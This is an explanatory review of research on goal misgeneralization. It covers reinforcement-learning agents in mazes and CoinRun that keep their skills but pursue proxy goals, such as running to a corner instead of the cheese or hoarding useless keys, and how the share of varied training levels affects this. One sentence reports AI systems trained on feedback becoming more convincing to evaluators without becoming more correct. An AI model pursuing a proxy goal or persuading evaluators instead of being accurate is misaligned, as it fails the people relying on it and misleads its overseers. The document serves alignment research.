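# How the Diversity of Training Data Affects Goal Misgeneralization

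## Intended goals, proxy goals and the training levels that tell them apart

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system, in a situation its training did not cover, keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The cause is training data in which two goals call for nearly the same behaviour in every situation. A system that learned either goal will do well in training, and the difference appears only when the situation changes. An obvious remedy is to vary the training situations until the two goals call for different behaviour. Researchers have begun to measure how much variation this takes, and their results differ a good deal between experiments.

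*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. Most of the relevant experiments, including these, use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

### Rewards, levels and regret

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment step by step and receives a number, the reward, after each action. The designer states the goal by writing a reward function, which sets the reward for each outcome. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. In experiments on goal misgeneralization, the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts it to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

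In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built a maze for a mouse on a grid of 13 by 13 squares, adapting an earlier maze by Langosco and colleagues. The mouse can move up, down, left or right. Reaching a piece of cheese earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is one run through the maze. A mouse that has not found the cheese after 128 steps gets nothing. The intended goal, which the designer wants and the reward function correctly rewards, is "go to the cheese". In training the cheese nearly always lies in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy goal, meaning a different goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour in most training situations.

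Each maze is a level, a generated instance of the environment with its own walls, starting square and cheese position. Designers train agents on many levels because, as Langosco and colleagues note, agents trained without that variety tend to memorize a sequence of moves that fails on other levels.

The return is what a policy earns over an episode, with later rewards counting for less. If π is the policy, θ the level and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1, the expected return is

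V(π; θ) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t. The mouse has only one reward to earn, so if it takes d steps to reach the cheese its return is γ^(d−1), and if it never gets there its return is 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, for instance, cheese at the end of a 15-step route is worth 0.99^14, or about 0.87. The shortest route is always the best one.

Regret is the best achievable return in a level minus the return the agent gets there:

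G(π; θ) = max V(·; θ) − V(π; θ)

A policy's regret in a level is the maximum return any policy could get there minus the policy's own return. If the shortest route to the cheese gives a return of 0.87, a mouse that takes it has a regret of 0, and a mouse that misses the cheese has a regret of 0.87. The regret over a collection of levels is the average of the regrets in each. Because the mouse can see the whole maze, a single policy can be optimal in every level and so have zero regret in all of them.

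### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Suppose the designer now moves the cheese to the middle of the maze. A mouse might run past it, take the shortest path to the top left corner and stay there. This is goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of a proxy goal in new situations at the expense of the intended goal. Another mouse might bump into walls or circle near its starting square. This is a capability failure, in which the agent cannot act competently in the new situation, whatever its goal.

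An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than one that loses its competence. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows this with an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When its view was flipped upside down, the agent got stuck. When the expert was replaced by a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and accumulated negative rewards, scoring far worse than the 0 or 1 it would usually have got by doing nothing or acting at random.

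Goal misgeneralization is harder to define formally. Langosco and colleagues compare the probability that a path came from an agent seeking some goal with the probability that it came from a "device", a policy that follows fixed rules without seeking a goal. If the first is higher and the reward is low, they call the failure goal misgeneralization. In a small grid, where they could compute both, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a policy that ran to the goal's old square and 0.07 for one that had memorized a single path and moved at random elsewhere. They concede that the computation becomes intractable in large environments and that a sensible prior over possible goals is hard to write down.

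Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, meaning that a little further tuning would be enough to make it do so. Under this stricter definition, a mouse that can find corners but could not find its way to the middle of a maze has a capability failure. In both definitions, "goal" describes outward behaviour, and the network need not contain anything like a desire.

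The term "low reward" is also imprecise. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that Langosco and colleagues never formally define how low the reward must be, and that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use regret instead. Regret gives a definite number, but Marklund and colleagues object that any measure of distance from the optimum groups harmless shortfalls with disasters. For example, the mouse that sits in the corner has high regret but harms nobody. Regret is therefore suitable for judging whether an agent learned the right goal, but it indicates little about how bad the consequences would be outside a maze.

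Goal misgeneralization also differs from a wrongly specified reward. If the designer had rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner, a mouse that ran there would earn full reward, and the mistake would be the designer's. Langosco and colleagues note that unwanted behaviour earns a high reward when the reward is misspecified, whereas a misgeneralizing agent scores poorly on the reward it was trained on. Shah and colleagues describe the feedback as incorrect in cases of misspecification, and as correct but underspecified in cases of goal misgeneralization, since several goals fit it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates misspecification with an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often.

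Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that the reward still favours the intended goal in the unusual levels where the two goals diverge. They acknowledge that real reward functions may go wrong in exactly these cases. If so, adding more of those levels would not help.

### Three mazes

Only some levels can teach the mouse the difference between the cheese and the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make this precise using the policies that are optimal for the proxy goal. V is the return under the intended goal, and V′ is the return under the proxy goal, which gives a reward of 1 the first time the mouse reaches the corner.

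A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal:

arg max V′(·; θ) ⊆ arg max V(·; θ)

A level is C-distinguishing, for a constant C of 0 or more, if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return under the intended goal. In terms of regret, there is a policy π in arg max V′(·; θ) with

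G(π; θ) > C

Three levels have the same walls and the same starting square, 8 steps from the corner, but the cheese is in a different place in each. The discount factor is again 0.99.

| Position of the cheese | Best possible return | Return of a mouse that runs to the corner and stays there | Regret | Type of level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the corner, 8 steps away | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0 | Non-distinguishing |
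| Elsewhere, 15 steps away | 0.87 | 0 | 0.87 | Distinguishing |
| Elsewhere, sealed off by walls | 0 | 0 | 0 | Non-distinguishing |

In the first maze, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese, so training there cannot favour one goal over the other. In the second maze, a mouse that stays in the corner gets no reward, so training will push against its policy. The third maze is easy to misjudge because the cheese is away from the corner, as in the second maze, but no policy can reach it. Every policy therefore earns 0 and is optimal for the intended goal, so training does not push the mouse to leave the corner.

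The third maze also shows that the definition is one-sided. It concerns only whether training in a level can penalize a mouse for pursuing the proxy, so it doesn't matter that many policies in this maze are optimal for the intended goal and useless for the proxy.

The word "some" in the second definition also matters, because policies that are optimal for the proxy goal can differ in regret. In the second maze, a mouse could run to the corner first and then walk on to the cheese. If that takes 21 more steps, its return is about 0.75 and its regret only 0.11. The proxy goal rewards only the first arrival at the corner, so this policy and the one that stays there are both optimal for the proxy, but the reward discourages this one far less. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore describe levels as "possibly" distinguishing. In an extreme case, the mouse can reach the cheese but walls block the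 corner. Every policy is then optimal for the proxy, including one that avoids the cheese, so the level counts as distinguishing, although it reveals little about what a corner-seeking mouse would do.

The constant C sets how much reward must be at stake for a level to count as distinguishing. When C is 0, every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing, but a larger C leaves some levels in neither class. For example, even a perfect mouse earns only 0.75 for cheese at the end of a 30-step route, so it cannot lose 0.8 by missing the cheese. That maze is neither 0.8-distinguishing nor non-distinguishing.

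### The distinguishing share and domain randomization

To control how often the two goals come apart, Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote two level generators. The first always puts the cheese in the top left corner. The second puts it on a random open square. Both build a wall on each free square with a probability of 25%, so the layouts are as varied in one as in the other. The training levels are a mixture:

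training distribution = (1 − α) × first generator + α × second generator

The distinguishing share, α, is the fraction of training levels drawn from the generator that makes mostly distinguishing levels. At α = 0.01, about 10 in every 1,000 training mazes come from that generator.

"Mostly" is needed because the second generator sometimes seals the cheese off and sometimes places it in the corner by chance (once in 169 mazes, if all squares are equally likely). These mazes provide no training signal against the proxy, so they have the same effect as a slightly smaller α. The share is also relative to one particular proxy, so a designer who has not thought of the corner as a rival goal cannot count the levels that rule it out.

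Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare several ways of using such a mixture. The standard one is domain randomization, which means training on levels sampled from a fixed distribution. In each round, the method draws a new batch of mazes, lets the mouse act in them and updates the policy on that experience. Because α stays the same throughout training, domain randomization is the natural setting for studying the effect of a given share. Other methods change the mixture while the agent learns.

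### Why the failure waits for new levels

At α = 0, a mouse that always runs to the corner has zero regret in every training level. Its training record is identical to that of a mouse that seeks cheese, and testing it on more mazes from the same generator would reveal nothing wrong. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result. If two goals have the same optimal policies throughout training but diverge badly elsewhere, a training procedure that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce one that pursues the wrong goal on new inputs. The theorem does not establish how likely this is. Langosco and colleagues treat the existence of such a proxy as necessary but not sufficient for goal misgeneralization. Which goal a network learns also depends on its inductive biases, the kinds of solution that its architecture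 and training algorithm favour.

With a small positive α, the intended goal earns only slightly more in training than the proxy goal. Returns in the maze lie between 0 and 1, so a mouse that ignores the cheese in every distinguishing level loses at most α on average. At α = 0.01 that loss is at most 0.01, which is easy to mistake for the ordinary imperfection of a trained network. But if the cheese is almost always elsewhere after deployment, the same mouse fails almost every time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore judge whether an agent learned the intended goal by its return on levels from the second generator. They also check its return on ordinary mazes and the return it would have earned under the proxy goal in the test mazes. If both are high while the true return is low, the mouse can navigate well but is going to the wrong place.

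Diverse training data does not by itself prevent goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues list training diverse enough to produce robust skills as a second precondition for it. Training on thousands of wall layouts teaches a mouse to find its way through any maze, so it can reach the corner of a maze it has never seen. Only variation in where the cheese lies relative to the corner distinguishes the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the corner, and a training set can include thousands of wall layouts without any such variation.

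*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) frames the wider problem as predicting how an agent will behave in unseen environments from knowledge of how it was trained. The experiments on training diversity test more narrowly how the rate of misgeneralization changes with α and with the kind of variation in the distinguishing levels. For example, the cheese might move to any square or only a short way from the corner, and a thousand altered mazes might differ from one another or be near copies. The published results do not point to a single threshold. Altering 2% of levels was enough to correct most of the failure in CoinRun, a simple platform game, but in the cheese maze agents still went to the corner when several percent of levels were altered.

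## Randomizing the goal's position: how often and how far it must move

The 2% result comes from an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with CoinRun, a game in which the agent has to collect a coin. The coin moved in only a few of the levels, but it could be placed anywhere. In their second experiment, with a game called Maze, the agents kept pursuing the proxy goal under what looks like much more variety. The cheese they had to reach moved in nearly every level, but it stayed near its usual corner.

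### CoinRun and Maze

Both games belong to Procgen, a suite of simple video games with generated levels. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 for touching the coin, which ends the episode. In standard levels the coin lies at the far right, next to a wall, so "go right" is a proxy goal for "get the coin". In the test levels the coin lies at a random reachable spot. An agent trained only on standard levels still dodges enemies in the test levels, but it generally runs past the coin to the end of the level.

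Both "go right" and "go to the wall" would explain this behaviour. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it in all 114 trials. Their network also contains a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no significant difference to it. The policy and the critic had therefore learned slightly different proxies. This difference hardly matters when choosing training levels, because a coin in the middle of a level is evidence against both proxies.

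Abdel Sadek and colleagues adapted their mouse and cheese from the game Maze. Kruskal's algorithm generates Maze's walls, leaving exactly one route between any two open squares. The original game puts the cheese on a random square. Langosco and colleagues kept it in the upper right corner during training. When they put the cheese on random squares again, the mouse ignored it and ran to that corner.

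The agents in both games saw only the pixels of the screen. They trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, using proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm, with a discount factor of 0.999. Langosco and colleagues report that the agents pursued the proxy consistently across ten training runs with different random seeds. They do not state how many runs they used for each data point in the experiments that add variety.

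A designer can add variety to either game by raising the distinguishing share or by widening the placement range, which is how far from its usual position the object may appear. With a wider range, the object is off its usual spot in most levels, but only by a limited distance.

### Moving the coin in a share of the levels

In the share experiment, each agent trained with a different probability that a level had a randomly placed coin. The plot by Langosco and colleagues covers probabilities from 0 to 20%, and the smallest one above zero is 2%, or about 2,000 of the 100,000 levels. They measured two failure rates for each agent:

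- Capability failure: the agent dies or gets stuck, so it reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. They measured this on the training levels, where the coin is usually at the end.
- Goal misgeneralization: the agent misses the coin and reaches the end of the level. They measured this on the test levels, where the coin is always at a random spot.

The two rates come from different sets of levels, so they can't be added. If an agent dies in a test level before reaching the end, the death doesn't count as misgeneralization, and the capability rate doesn't include it. A misgeneralization rate of 10% therefore doesn't mean that the agent collected the coin in the other 90% of test levels.

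The misgeneralization rate also needs a baseline. The coin in CoinRun often lies on the way to the right, so an agent that ignores it will still touch it some of the time. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. This gives the failure rate of a policy that ignores the coin, which is well below 100%.

In the paper *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent had also trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right. On 50,000 levels with the coin elsewhere, it still got the coin in 59.13% of them. The paper compares this result with that of a blind agent that only cycles at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and to the right. Without that baseline, the result could suggest that the standard agent had more or less learned the intended goal.

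Even with no randomized coins in training, Langosco and colleagues found a misgeneralization rate somewhat lower than their baseline. The coin still had some influence on that agent, although nothing in its training had required it to look for one. With coins randomized in 2% of training levels, the rate fell steeply, to about a third of the rate at 0% in the first public version of the plot.

Langosco and colleagues describe goal generalization at 2% randomization as "greatly improved" and add that more randomization helps. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later wrote that training with 2% "prevents" goal misgeneralization in CoinRun. That claim is stronger than the plot supports, because more randomization reduced the failure further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues are right, however, that the earlier experiment did not test any share between zero and 2%. A share well below 2% could therefore correct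 most of the failure, but correcting all of it, if that is possible, takes more than 2%.

Another limitation of the experiment is that the randomized training levels place the coin in the same way as the test levels, so the 2% agent had already seen coins all over the level. This is the paper's only Procgen experiment in which agents trained on levels like the test levels. The result shows that a small sample of the deployment conditions can be enough to correct the agent, but not whether the agent would look for a coin in a kind of place where it had never found one.

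### A coin near the end of the level

Shah and colleagues instead varied the range of coin positions in CoinRun. They set the coin's horizontal position as a percentage of the level's length and let it drop onto the first solid surface below. For each agent, they chose where the range began, and the coin could appear at 10% steps from there to the right-hand end of the level. They then tested each agent on several ranges, including ranges wider than its training range, so agents did have to find coins in new places.

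An agent that trained with the coin in the rightmost 20% of the level collected coins placed anywhere in the level, so it had not just learned where coins were likely to be. Agents that trained with the coin fixed at the end failed, as they had in Langosco and colleagues' experiments. These agents earned nearly the same reward when Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, which suggests that they collected coins only by accident.

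The 20% in this experiment is a distance along the level, while the 2% in the earlier one is a share of levels. With steps of 10%, the coin can be at 80%, 90% or 100% of the level's length, if both ends are included. That puts it away from the end in about two thirds of levels, about 33 times as many as with a 2% share. Shah and colleagues conclude that "even mild diversity" in coin position is enough. The diversity is mild in how far the coin moves, but it is present in most of the training data.

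An agent can lose its whole reward even when the coin has moved only a short way. In videos that Shah and colleagues published, the agent trained with a fixed coin runs to the end of the level and stays there until time runs out, getting no reward. It would have to turn back to collect a coin it had missed by a few steps, and the proxy goal gives it no reason to do so.

Shah and colleagues also trained their agents differently from Langosco and colleagues, in ways that may have helped. They used another algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with a memory of earlier frames. Their agents could train on nearly 100 million generated levels, about a thousand times as many as in the earlier experiment. They averaged the results over ten seeds, with up to 500,000 updates to the network in each run, and evaluated each agent on 1,000 episodes. From each run they kept the version of the network with the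 highest average reward, which may make the results look better than if they had used the last version. They report average reward, which falls both when the agent misses the coin and when it dies, so their results do not separate the two kinds of failure.

### Cheese near the corner of the maze

A wider placement range worked much less well in Maze. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a region of the upper right corner, using regions of size 1 to 16, then tested them with the cheese on any square of the maze. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agents still used location as a proxy "until the region is quite large". Langosco and colleagues call this somewhat surprising and do not say at what size the behaviour changed.

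They do not define "size" either, but it almost certainly means the side length of a square region. If it meant the number of cells, the largest region would be 4 by 4, which is too small to call quite large. Later work on one of these networks also describes the region as the top right 5 by 5. A region of size 5 therefore contains 25 cells, some of which may be walls.

Maze size complicates the comparison. In an online discussion of this kind of agent, Monte M notes that the cheese can be close to the corner in any maze but far from it only in large ones. A region of size 5 may cover every square of a small maze, so that the cheese could be anywhere, but it covers only a small part of a large maze. Average test reward obscures this difference, because a mouse that runs to the corner of a small maze has a fair chance of coming across the cheese. Monte M's plots avoid the problem by showing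 the success rate over 10,000 random mazes separately for each distance between the cheese and the corner.

### Why so many altered levels can teach so little

In an idealized maze, the cheese can be off the corner in almost every level without giving the mouse much reason to change its goal. Suppose the corner region is an open block of 3 by 3 squares, which the mouse can enter only at the square diagonally opposite the corner square, 4 steps away from it. In each training level the cheese is equally likely to be on any of the nine squares, so it is off the corner square in eight levels out of nine, or 89%.

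Consider a mouse that takes a shortest route to the corner and looks for the cheese only after arriving. If it comes across the cheese on the way, it eats it and the episode ends. Its route covers five of the nine squares, so in five levels it loses nothing. In the other four it has to turn back:

| Position of the cheese | Levels out of 9 | Steps from the entrance by the best route | Steps if the mouse visits the corner first | Extra steps |
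|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the mouse's route | 5 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 | 0 |
| Off the route, 1 step from the corner | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Off the route, 2 steps from the corner | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Off the route, 3 steps from the corner | 1 | 1 | 7 | 6 |

This mouse takes 16 extra steps over the nine levels, an average of about 1.8 per level. Suppose it starts 20 steps from the entrance, the cheese is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. The best possible return averages 0.810 and this mouse averages 0.796, so its average regret is only 0.014. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, the regret falls to about 0.002.

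In a different training set, the cheese is in the corner in 98% of levels and far away in the other 2%. The same mouse searches only near the corner, so it gets nothing in that 2%. If the best return there is also about 0.8, its average regret is 0.02 × 0.8, or 0.016, which is slightly more than in the first training set, where the cheese is off the corner in 89% of levels. Counting altered levels would make the first training set look more than forty times as informative as the second, even though this mouse's average regret is about the same in both.

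The same calculation works for an open block of any size. If the side is n squares, the cheese is off the corner in a fraction 1 − 1/n² of levels, and going to the corner first costs on average

2(n − 1)³ / n²

extra steps. To get this, note that a cheese off the route and k steps from the corner costs 2k extra steps, and that the values of k for all the squares off the route add up to (n − 1)³.

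| Side of the block | Levels with the cheese off the corner | Average extra steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 89% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 96% | 5.1 |
| 10 | 99% | 14.6 |
| 16 | 99.6% | 26.4 |

The share of altered levels is already close to its maximum at a side of 5, while the loss from going to the corner first becomes about five times as large between 5 and 16. An experimenter who reported only the share would miss nearly all of this increase. The pattern fits the slow improvement that Langosco and colleagues saw as the region grew, although lost reward may be only part of the explanation. Their mazes also have only one route between any two squares, so a mouse may need many steps to reach an adjacent square, and the real detours can be much longer than in the open grid of the example.

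Some variety in the cheese's position is enough to rule out the crudest proxy, the corner square itself. A mouse that goes to the exact corner and stays there misses the cheese in four of the nine levels of the 3 by 3 example. Its return averages 0.45, while the best possible is 0.81, so it has a strong reason to change. The small region gives the mouse much less reason to give up the wider corner area.

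Training only on levels with the cheese inside the block cannot correct a mouse that goes straight to the cheese when the cheese is there and otherwise goes to the corner. The mouse has zero regret in every such level, however many the designer generates. Letting the cheese appear anywhere in the maze in 2% of levels would penalize this policy, if only slightly.

Real networks show something similar. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examined a maze network trained by Langosco and colleagues and found that some of its channels, which are separate maps of activity, indicate a direction through the maze. When the cheese was in the top right 5 by 5 squares, where it had been placed during training, following these directions led to the cheese. When it was elsewhere, they often led to the top right instead. The network had learned to find the cheese within the training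 region but still tended to head for the corner when the cheese was outside it. The result is less clear-cut than in the example of the imaginary mouse, because the directions did not always go wrong outside the region.

### A small range in a small share of levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied both how often and how far the cheese moved in their own maze. In a share α of the training levels, they placed the cheese somewhere in a region of c by c squares around its usual corner. The value of c ranged from 1, where the cheese never moved, to 13, where it could be anywhere in the maze. They trained the agents for 200 million steps and tested them on 256 levels with the cheese placed anywhere, averaging the results over several seeds.

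Domain randomization gave low returns at every value of c, while methods that present distinguishing levels more often did better in some cases. It failed even at c = 13, the widest range, where the mixture is the same as in the main experiment. There, domain randomization learned the right goal when about 10% of levels were altered, so the share of altered levels in this test must have been lower. The test therefore cannot show how much a narrower range would have hurt if there had been enough altered levels. It does show that, at a low share, letting the cheese move further was not enough for agents to learn the right goal.

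Another test from the same paper suggests that an agent's goal improves gradually, position by position. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one trained agent from each set-up on 122 versions of a single maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. As α rose, the agents found the cheese in a larger proportion of the positions. Average return on random mazes doesn't show this, because an agent that succeeds some of the time in every position could have the same average as one that always succeeds near the corner and never elsewhere. Each map of the results shows one seed out of eight, so the exact pattern may vary between runs.

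None of these experiments isolates the effect of the game. A short range was enough in CoinRun and not in Maze, but the CoinRun agents that learned from it also had a different algorithm, a memory and about a thousand times as many levels to draw on. The most direct test would be to train one kind of agent on both games and vary separately how often the goal moves and how far. In CoinRun, for example, the coin could appear somewhere in the last 20% of the level in only 2% of levels, a combination that neither Langosco and colleagues nor Shah and colleagues report testing.

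## When rare distinguishing levels fail to prevent a proxy goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained one kind of agent by domain randomization on three small games. They varied the share of distinguishing levels, in which the intended goal and the proxy goal lead to different behavior. In two of the games, agents kept pursuing the proxy until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In the third, about 1% was enough to prevent this.

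### Three games on a grid

All three games put a mouse in a 13 by 13 maze with a limit of 128 steps. The agent receives the maze as a stack of grids of ones and zeros rather than as a picture. One grid marks the walls, another marks the mouse, and others mark the objects.

In Cheese in the Corner, the maze from the opening section, the cheese is in the top left corner in ordinary levels and on a random square in altered ones.

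In Cheese on a Dish, the proxy goal is to reach a dish instead of the corner. Each maze contains cheese and a dish, and touching either one ends the episode, but only the cheese earns a reward. In ordinary levels the cheese and the dish share a random square, and in altered levels they are on different squares. To make the agent more likely to pursue the proxy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked the dish in six identical grids and the cheese in only one.

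Matthew Barnett suggested Keys and Chests in 2019, and Langosco and colleagues built a version of it from Heist, another Procgen game. The agent collects keys in a maze and uses them to open chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and is the only way to earn a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it tried to collect the keys already in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and left a chest closed for the rest of the episode.

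Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to collect keys because it comes across keys more often than it earns rewards. This proxy is harder to separate from the intended goal than reaching a corner is, because an agent must collect some keys to earn any reward. The agents trained only on levels with many chests, so the experiment could not show how many key-rich levels it would have taken to correct their goal.

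In the version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and altered levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The mouse can open at most three chests in either kind of level, and the episode ends when it opens the third.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Altered levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese on a random square |
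| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish on separate random squares |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as opening chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

The altered levels of Keys and Chests penalize the proxy less than those of the other two games do. If the mouse opened the three chests at steps 10, 20 and 30, its return would be 2.94 with the discount factor of 0.999 that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used. If it first spent 60 extra steps gathering every key, its return would still be 2.77, a loss of about 6%. The loss becomes large only when the detour makes the mouse reach the 128-step limit with chests unopened. In Cheese on a Dish, by contrast, a mouse that goes to the dish first ends the episode and gets no reward.

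### How many altered levels each agent saw

In all three games, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of altered levels, α, from 0.00001 to 0.1 (0.001% to 10%). They added two baselines in which the agent sees no altered levels (α = 0) or only altered levels (α = 1).

The network was a version of IMPALA, a convolutional design for processing images, with no memory of earlier steps. Langosco and colleagues had used the same basic design. The training algorithm was again proximal policy optimization. Training lasted 200 million steps in the two cheese games and 400 million in Keys and Chests. For each value of α, the results average eight runs with different random seeds in Cheese in the Corner, three in Cheese on a Dish and five in Keys and Chests.

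The mouse practised in 256 mazes at once, for 128 steps in each, before the algorithm updated the policy and drew new mazes. A run of 200 million steps therefore has about 6,100 rounds and 1.56 million mazes, which gives a sense of how much evidence each share supplies:

| Share of altered levels (α) | Altered levels in the whole run | How often they appear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | about 16 | one every 390 rounds |
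| 0.01% | about 160 | one every 39 rounds |
| 0.1% | about 1,600 | one every 4 rounds |
| 1% | about 16,000 | 2 or 3 in every round |
| 10% | about 160,000 | about 26 in every round |

After training, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested each agent on 256 levels from the altered generator and recorded its average return.

In Cheese in the Corner, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 7% of altered levels, so even a perfect mouse averages a return of a little over 0.9. The agents trained at α = 1 show what is achievable in practice. Complete failure corresponds to a return of about 0.1, because a mouse that always runs to the corner would still come across the cheese by accident in roughly one maze out of ten. This estimate assumes an open grid, where a shortest route from a random square to the corner covers 12 squares on average and the cheese could be on any of about 126.

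### The shares at which agents learned the intended goal

In Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, agents trained by domain randomization had low returns on the altered levels until α reached about 10%. In Cheese on a Dish, their returns were already high when α was about 1% and fell at lower values of α.

These figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude. Abdel Sadek and colleagues plot the returns on a logarithmic scale, with a single division covering 1% to 10%, and describe the thresholds as "around" these values. The figures therefore don't establish that 9% would fail in the corner maze or that 11% is safe.

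Agents can fail even after seeing thousands of altered levels if those levels are a small enough part of the data. At α = 1%, a mouse in Cheese in the Corner had seen about 16,000 mazes with the cheese on a random square, and it still headed for the corner when tested. The CoinRun agent trained with 2% of its coins moved had seen only about 2,000 altered levels.

This failure can be easy to miss in the training returns. At α = 1%, ignoring displaced cheese lowers average return by at most 0.01, whereas walls block every route to the cheese in about 18% of the ordinary mazes. Walls easily close off a corner because it has only two neighbouring squares.

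The three games share a network, an algorithm and a batch size, so the tenfold gap between Cheese in the Corner and Cheese on a Dish is the best evidence that the required share depends on the task. One plausible reason is that the cheese moves around in ordinary levels of Cheese on a Dish, so the mouse already knows how to reach any square and only has to learn which object to follow. In Cheese in the Corner, ordinary levels give the mouse practice only on routes to one square, so the rare altered levels have to teach it both that the cheese matters and how to reach the rest of the maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it would not cover Keys and Chests, where ordinary levels already teach the mouse to reach keys and chests anywhere. The small loss from collecting too many keys may be the reason in that game.

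### Checking that the agents were competent

A low return on altered levels could also mean that the mouse could not find its way. To rule this out, Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked each agent's return on 256 ordinary levels and its proxy return on the altered ones. They did not train any agent on the proxy reward.

In both cheese games, return on ordinary levels was high at every value of α, so the agents had learned to navigate new mazes. On the altered levels, proxy return was high where true return was low, and it fell as true return rose. No single proxy reward could be defined for Keys and Chests, so the measure was the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. An altered level has only three chests, so a mouse carrying more than three keys is collecting keys it cannot use.

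In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse can't always reach the corner, which limits the proxy return. The altered generator can put a wall on the corner square, which should happen in a quarter of the mazes. If the mouse can reach an open corner about 82% of the time, as in ordinary mazes, then it can reach the corner in only about 62% of altered mazes. A proxy return of 0.6 would therefore mean that the mouse goes to the corner whenever it can. In the other 38% or so, the mouse can't reach the corner, and a failure to find the cheese is harder to attribute to any goal.

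The measurements support the diagnosis of goal misgeneralization to different degrees in the three games. In Cheese on a Dish, a high proxy return shows that the mouse can reach an arbitrary square in a new maze, so it could have reached the cheese. In Cheese in the Corner, it shows only that the mouse can reach the corner. If the mouse had never learned to reach the middle of a maze, the stricter definition by Shah and colleagues would class its behavior as a capability failure. Testing whether a little further training corrects these mice would settle the question, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not report such a test.

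One failure in Keys and Chests went in the opposite direction. Agents trained only on key-rich levels (α = 1) did poorly on chest-rich levels, which are the ordinary levels in the rest of the experiment. Replacing all the ordinary data with altered data filled one gap in the training distribution, but it meant the agents never saw a level in which keys were scarce.

### Blind spots within a single maze

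Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents with the cheese in 122 different positions and mapped the average return for each position. Some of these maps contain isolated squares where the agent fails although it succeeds on most of the others. The researchers call these squares blind spots and take them as a sign that none of their methods produces a perfectly robust agent. Each square is less than 1% of the positions, so an agent with five blind spots would lose only about 0.04 of its average return and, on the plot of returns against α, would look like an agent that had learned the intended goal.

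The colours do not show what the mouse does when the cheese is in a blind spot. It might run to the corner, a remnant of the proxy goal, or get stuck behind a wall. All the maps also use the same walls and starting square, so the blind spots may be specific to that layout. Plotting proxy return for each cheese position in several mazes would show whether the mouse still runs to the corner and whether the blind spots depend on the layout.

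### Why 2% went further in CoinRun

In the CoinRun experiment by Langosco and colleagues, moving the coin in 2% of levels cut the failure rate to about a third of what it was when the coin never moved. The corner maze needed about 10%. The two experiments differ in many ways, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested only a few of those differences, all within their own games.

| | CoinRun | Cheese in the Corner | Did Abdel Sadek and colleagues vary it? |
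|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | Pixels | Grids of ones and zeros | Only the number of dish grids, in Cheese on a Dish |
| Training levels | 100,000, used repeatedly | About 1.56 million, new in each round | No |
| Training length | 200 million steps | 200 million steps | Yes, up to 1.5 billion steps, in Cheese on a Dish |
| Learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.00005 | No |
| Bonus for random actions | 0.01 | 0.001 | No |
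| Measure of success | How often the agent misses the coin and reaches the end | Average return | No |

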